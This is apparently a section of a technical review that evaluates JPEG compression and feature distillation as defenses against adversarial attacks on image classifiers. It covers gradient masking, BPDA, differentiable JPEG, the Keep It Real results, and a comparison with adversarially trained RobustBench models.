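The paper is inconsistent about which band gets the larger quantisation step in feature distillation. The main description assigns it to the malicious-defense band, as Liu and colleagues do, but the caption to the plots of the step search assigns it to the accuracy-sensitive band. If the caption matches the code, the experiment used a step of 70 for the bands that feature distillation is supposed to preserve. That would help to explain the 21-point loss of clean accuracy, and the results would be weak evidence about the original design. However, the caption may be mislabelled,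 since the description of the method agrees with the reported step values.

The paper also gives two clean accuracies for Fashion-MNIST with the chosen steps. Its description of the search gives 89.3%, but its results tables show a drop of 8.2 points from 93.6%, to 85.3%. The lower figure would explain more of the defense's poor performance under weak attacks.

It is also unclear whether Mahmood and colleagues compressed the images before the main attacks, as they did in the step search. They write that they used the two-pass version, but if both passes came after the attack, the defense gave no more protection than one pass would.

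### Why small images may suffer more

An 8×8 JPEG block covers 1/16 of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture but only 1/784 of a 224×224 ImageNet picture. A wheel 4 pixels wide in the CIFAR-10 picture would be 28 pixels wide in the ImageNet picture. At 4 pixels, the wheel is half a block wide, and the network needs middle and high frequency bands to recognise it. At 28 pixels, it spans several blocks, and lower bands contain most of its shape.

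The malicious-defense band may therefore contain texture the network can do without in an ImageNet picture, but the outline of an object in a CIFAR-10 picture. Large quantisation steps in that band would then do more damage on CIFAR-10. A small image also leaves the network less information to use when quantisation spoils part of it. Mahmood and colleagues make a similar point about defenses in general: an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a defense can alter more of them before accuracy drops.

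The two sets of experiments differ in perturbation size as well as image size. Mahmood and colleagues tuned their steps on perturbations 6 to 19 times as large as the ε of 0.008 that Liu and colleagues used for tuning, and so chose steps about twice as large. Separating the effects of these differences would require testing the original steps of 20 and 30 on CIFAR-10 with a budget near 0.008, or the steps of 40 and 70 on ImageNet, which neither paper does. The re-test is therefore good evidence that feature distillation does not carry over easily to small images with large perturbations, but weaker evidence against the ImageNet results.

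### JPEG as a baseline in 2026

Recent work still uses plain JPEG as a baseline. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a filter modelled on the electrical connections between light-sensing cells in the eye, placing each method in front of ResNet-50, VGG19 and Inception-V3.

| Method | FGSM | PGD |
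|---|---|---|
| JPEG and bit-depth reduction, reported together | about 20% | about 10% |
| Retina filter, range over three CNNs | 56–71% | 44–68% |

Adversarial training also did better than JPEG. When Yue and colleagues added random black and white pixels to the training images, the retina filter's accuracy under attack rose by about 20 points on average, but JPEG and bit-depth reduction gained little or became less robust. The combined figure for these two methods is too rough to compare closely with the ImageNet results, but both are consistent with mild preprocessing giving little protection against FGSM.

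Yue and colleagues built a differentiable version of the retina filter and found that the filter's advantage disappeared when gradients could pass through it during training. They attribute this to attackers being able to exploit such gradients.

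## Accuracy when the attacker computes through the defense

An attacker who knows the quantisation table can include the compression in the gradient calculation, instead of attacking the network alone and hoping that the perturbation survives compression. JPEG's rounding makes the gradient harder to calculate but does not prevent the attack, and plain JPEG loses nearly all its protection against such attackers. Feature distillation did better in its designers' own test, but they did not report the perturbation budget, and their attack was probably weak.

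### Why rounding hides the gradient

To attack the whole system, the attacker needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels before compression. By the chain rule, this is the network's derivative multiplied by the derivative of the compression. The rounding makes the compression's derivative zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no useful gradient.

But a derivative describes only very small changes. With a step of 30, for example, the derivative at a coefficient of 74 is zero, yet raising the coefficient to 76 changes the reconstructed value from 60 to 90. The harmful perturbation still exists and is only harder to find.

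Gradient masking occurs when a defense leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking caused by their design, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

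Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A defense can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs, so *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against treating the list as a conclusive test.

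### Differentiable JPEG

One way around the rounding is to replace it with a function that has a useful slope. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, put a differentiable approximation of JPEG into the network they attacked. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives their replacement for rounding as

$$\mathrm{round}_{\text{approx}}(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3,$$

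where $x$ is the coefficient divided by its quantisation step. With a step of 30, a coefficient of 74 now comes back as about 63 instead of 60. The slope there is 0.65, while for a coefficient of 6 it is only 0.12. The approximation thus gives the attacker a stronger signal near a rounding boundary, where a small change can alter the result.

Shin and Song attacked several models with different compression levels at once. Against a model defended with JPEG, their images succeeded up to 691 times as often as those from the baseline attack. A ratio that large is possible only if the baseline succeeded on less than 0.15% of images, so we can't infer the new attack's success rate from the ratio alone. In 2024, Reich and colleagues published another differentiable JPEG, which Fardin and colleagues describe as research on image quality rather than adversarial protection.

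### BPDA

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, keeps the real compression when computing the network's answer. It uses a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. If $f$ is the network's loss and $g$ the compression, the simplest version is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The attacker compresses the current image, computes the gradient at the compressed version, and applies it to the uncompressed one. In the backward pass, this treats compression as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. But the attacker still uses the real defense in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using a smooth replacement in both passes was much less effective against some defenses and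 failed completely against others.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the five image transformations that Guo, Rana and colleagues had proposed, including JPEG. They attacked JPEG using BPDA, with the identity function standing in for compression when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the five transformations, and every attack produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen. They do not give a separate figure for JPEG.

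The attack budget is unclear. The text gives a typical (root-mean-square) pixel change of 0.05, or 13 brightness levels, but the results table gives 0.005, or about one level. The smaller figure is more plausible because the text equates the budget with 1% of the image's overall magnitude, and typical pixel values are around 0.5.

### Liu and colleagues' BPDA test

Liu and colleagues ran BPDA for 100 iterations against one-pass feature distillation and four other kinds of preprocessing, using the CNN Inception v3. They tested feature distillation with its normal quantisation steps of 20 and 30, then with those steps doubled and tripled.

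| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 77% | 0% |
| Quilting | 72% | 0% |
| TVM | 68% | 0% |
| JPEG at QF 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG at QF 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG at QF 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature distillation, normal steps | 77% | 10% |
| Feature distillation, doubled steps | 76% | 42% |
| Feature distillation, tripled steps | 74% | 60% |

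With the normal quantisation steps, which Liu and colleagues used in their main gray-box tests, BPDA succeeded on 90% of the images. The abstract of *Feature Distillation* claims about 60% accuracy against BPDA with a loss of about 1% on clean images, but no reported result achieves both. Tripling the steps gives 60% accuracy against BPDA but lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense is "not completely immune" to BPDA and say they know of no published defense that is.

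The results suggest that feature distillation has a real advantage over standard JPEG. Liu and colleagues argue that JPEG needs a very low QF to remove BPDA's perturbation from the lowest frequencies, and that this makes the high-frequency steps needlessly large. The comparison below supports this argument, assuming that feature distillation's 15 finely quantised bands are the lowest in frequency. The last column divides accuracy under attack by the share of originally correct answers that remain correct after compression, assuming that compression corrects no mistakes.

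| Defense | Average step, 15 lowest luminance bands | Attacked accuracy, adjusted for clean errors |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at QF 75 | 8 | 0% |
| Feature distillation, normal steps | 20 | 10% |
| JPEG at QF 20 | 38 | 39% |
| Feature distillation, doubled steps | 40 | 43% |
| Feature distillation, tripled steps | 60 | 63% |
| JPEG at QF 10 | 75 | 58% |

After this adjustment, accuracy under attack depends mostly on how coarse the low-frequency quantisation steps are, whichever table is used. The redesigned table's advantage is fewer errors on clean images at the same low-frequency coarseness.

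### Whether that attack was strong enough

An attacked accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without the attack budget, the most the attacker can change each pixel. It would be impressive with a budget of 16 levels, but much less so with a budget of one. Liu and colleagues also do not show how accuracy changes with the budget, which would have helped to reveal any gradient masking.

The stand-in gradient is another weakness because it uses the identity function, which assumes that a change to a coefficient passes through the compression at full size. On average, this is nearly true where clean coefficients vary widely compared with the quantisation step, but not where most of them round to zero. Under the Laplace model, the share of a small change that survives is as follows.

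| Standard deviation of clean coefficients | Step 30 | Step 60 | Step 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 12% | 2% |
| 30 | 92% | 73% | 52% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 94% |

At the tripled steps, the identity function overstates the effect of a change in the first row by a factor of about fifty, so the attacker uses much of the budget on patterns that the compression erases. Some of the rise from 10% to 60% may therefore come from a worse attack rather than a better defense. An attacker could correct the overstatement by weighting each frequency band's gradient by the share of that band that survives compression, or by training a network to imitate the compression.

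It is also unclear whether 100 iterations were enough. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on when the attack stopped improving, and they consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand.

Sample size is the least serious of these problems. If attacked accuracy is again measured on 100 images, a result of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69%, which is enough to show some resistance to this attack. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not make the attack stronger.

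Liu and colleagues did not report a BPDA test of two-pass mode, and the 16ε rule guarantees protection in that mode only for small budgets. With a budget of 4 levels, the squared changes to one block's coefficients add up to at most 1,024. Moving a coefficient by half of a 20-unit quantisation step uses 100 of that total, so the attacker can push at most 10 coefficients per block over a rounding boundary. Rounding then turns each change of 10 into a change of 20. An attacker who knows the quantisation table could therefore make the second pass enlarge the perturbation.

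### An independent BPDA test

Only one independent white-box test of feature distillation seems to exist. No one appears to have published results against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning for each defense. The query attack by Mahmood and colleagues was adaptive but did not compute gradients through the compression.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, ran the BPDA attack on 100 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly. After 50 rounds, accuracy was about 40% with feature distillation and below 5% with plain JPEG, SHIELD, TVM and two other defenses. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues built their own defense on feature distillation, so they had a reason to choose a favourable version of it.

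The 40% accuracy probably overstates the protection, because an attack that accepted any wrong label would probably have done better. The attacker aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label per image and reached it less than 20% of the time, so more than 40% of the images received some other wrong label. Qiu and colleagues continued the attacks on their own defenses until the perturbation reached its limit, but they report results for feature distillation only up to 50 rounds. The limit was a typical pixel change of 0.05, the doubtful figure from the text of Athalye and colleagues' paper.

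Their code may also have differed from the published method. They measured a typical pixel change of 0.134 from feature distillation, more than three times the 0.041 from SHIELD, which compresses blocks at QFs from 20 to 80. Liu and colleagues reported image-quality scores for their quantisation table close to those of JPEG at QF 75, so feature distillation should have changed pixels less than SHIELD did. A change of 0.134, or about 34 brightness levels, would make the identity function a poor approximation of the defense, and BPDA would then fail for reasons unrelated to the quantisation table.

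Qiu and colleagues wanted the preprocessing to change the image a lot, so that BPDA's approximation would fail. Their best defense applies feature distillation and then randomly distorts the image. It kept 58% accuracy against an attack that combined BPDA with averaging over the random distortions.

A cruder attack was much more effective than BPDA. The attacker computed perturbations for the random distortion alone and kept trying until one still worked after feature distillation's compression. After 10,000 rounds, or about 20 hours, accuracy was 8%. The high accuracy under BPDA therefore came largely from masking.

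Applying feature distillation twice increased the number of rounds the attack needed to reach a 50% success rate from 59 to 538. This is surprising because a second pass with the same table should barely change the image. The result is another reason to doubt that the code matched the published design.

### Stronger attacks on plain JPEG

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested plain JPEG much more thoroughly, placing it in front of a ResNet-50 and using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for most attacks. Compression lowered clean accuracy from about 81% to 70.3%. The table gives accuracy under attack at three budgets.

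| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the network alone | 65.7% | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Attack that only tries to make JPEG distort the image | 68.7% | 64.8% | 53.0% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 18.7% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| PGD through differentiable JPEG | 8.7% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| BPDA with a trained stand-in | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Räber and colleagues call the first attack black-box, but this report calls it gray-box because the attacker has the network's gradients and does not know about the compression. At the smallest budget, accuracy falls from 65.7% to 5.2% when the attacker knows about JPEG. Nearly all the protection measured in the gray-box test therefore depends on the attacker ignoring the compression.

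The trained stand-in is a U-Net, an image-to-image network that learned to reproduce JPEG's output. The attack through it ran for 100 steps, while the other PGD-based attacks usually ran for 10, so its lead may partly reflect the extra steps. With 400 steps, PGD through differentiable JPEG reduced accuracy to 0.3% at 4/255 and 1.4% at 2/255, on a subset of 5,000 images.

These results suggest that Liu and colleagues' BPDA accuracy figures are too high. JPEG at QF 20 lowered the clean accuracy of their Inception v3 by 10 points, about as much as JPEG lowered the ResNet-50's here, so the compression was probably of similar strength. Yet they report 34% accuracy under attack, compared with the ResNet-50's 1.4% at a budget of 2/255, which is almost the same as the 0.008 in their tuning experiments. Unless their BPDA budget was much smaller than that, a stronger attack would probably have lowered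 all their nonzero figures, including those for feature distillation.

*Keep It Real* also contains a clear example of gradient masking. Prior work had claimed that repeated JPEG compression strengthens the defense. With 50 rounds of compression, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.9% when the attacker computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when the attacker computed it through a single round.

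Shin and Song's approximation helps to explain this, because after one round of quantisation most coefficients are close to multiples of their steps, where the approximation's slope is nearly zero. The gradient through many rounds is a product of these slopes, so it vanishes even though the later rounds hardly change the image.

### Realistic reconstructions and the choice of table

Räber and colleagues also attacked learned compressors, which use neural networks to encode and decode images. Some have a setting for realism, or how closely the reconstructed images as a group resemble natural photographs. A realistic compressor may replace leaves lost in compression with plausible new ones, even if they differ from the originals.

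The table compares JPEG with CRDR, a learned compressor with adjustable realism. All results are for white-box PGD with 400 steps.

| Defense | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 19.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Realism also raises clean accuracy, but this does not explain all of the gain under attack. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, attacked accuracy is 31% of clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic images stay closer to the classifier's training images, and that invented detail masks the perturbation.

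They argue that the benefit is not gradient masking, since the loss changes about equally erratically with low and high realism. But in both cases it changes about six times as much as it does for the classifier alone, so both versions may hide some adversarial examples. Accuracy with high realism also fell from 36.1% to 19.2% at 4/255 as the number of steps rose from 10 to 400, and the true accuracy could be even lower.

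This finding has little direct bearing on the quantisation table. A JPEG decoder only multiplies the stored integers by their steps, so no table can make it generate plausible texture. A table could at most reduce unnatural artefacts such as visible block edges. Feature distillation might help because it keeps more fine texture than standard JPEG with similarly coarse low-frequency steps, but Räber and colleagues did not compare tables.

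### Comparison with adversarial training

The main alternative to preprocessing is adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks ImageNet models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Räber and colleagues tested 11 of the leaderboard's top models with PGD at the same budget, which allows a fairly close comparison. They also quote results for an older adversarially trained network by Engstrom and colleagues (2019). For the preprocessing defenses, the table gives the result of the most effective attack in their main comparison.

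| System, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50 with high-realism CRDR | 61.7% | 34.5% |
| Older adversarially trained network | 62.4% | 33.2% |
| 11 leading RobustBench models | 75.9–81.5% | 58.0–70.7% |

Many of the leading models use larger, newer architectures than ResNet-50, which explains part of their advantage. But even the 2019 network is more than six times as accurate under attack as the ResNet-50 with JPEG.

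PGD may overstate the robustness of some of the leading models. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, reports that RobustBench's ImageNet models score 26–64% under AutoAttack, so the 70.7% is probably too high. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. According to *VanillaBench*, the robust models' clean accuracy averages 17.9 points below that of the best ordinary ImageNet model and 9.5 points below that of the median one.

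Feature distillation has no comparable result. Its 60% accuracy under BPDA covers only images that the undefended network classified correctly, and would be about 47% over all images. That would place it between the 2019 network and the current leaders only if the budget had been 4/255 and the attack had been close to the strongest possible. The budget is unknown, and the results for plain JPEG suggest that the attack was far from the strongest.

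Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR compression in front of 11 adversarially trained networks, and it lowered both clean and attacked accuracy for all of them. Among the models that don't use MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, the most robust model's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.2% at 4/255. They suggest that compression removes features these networks rely on, or that the networks have adapted too closely to uncompressed images and PGD noise. Either problem could also affect feature distillation.
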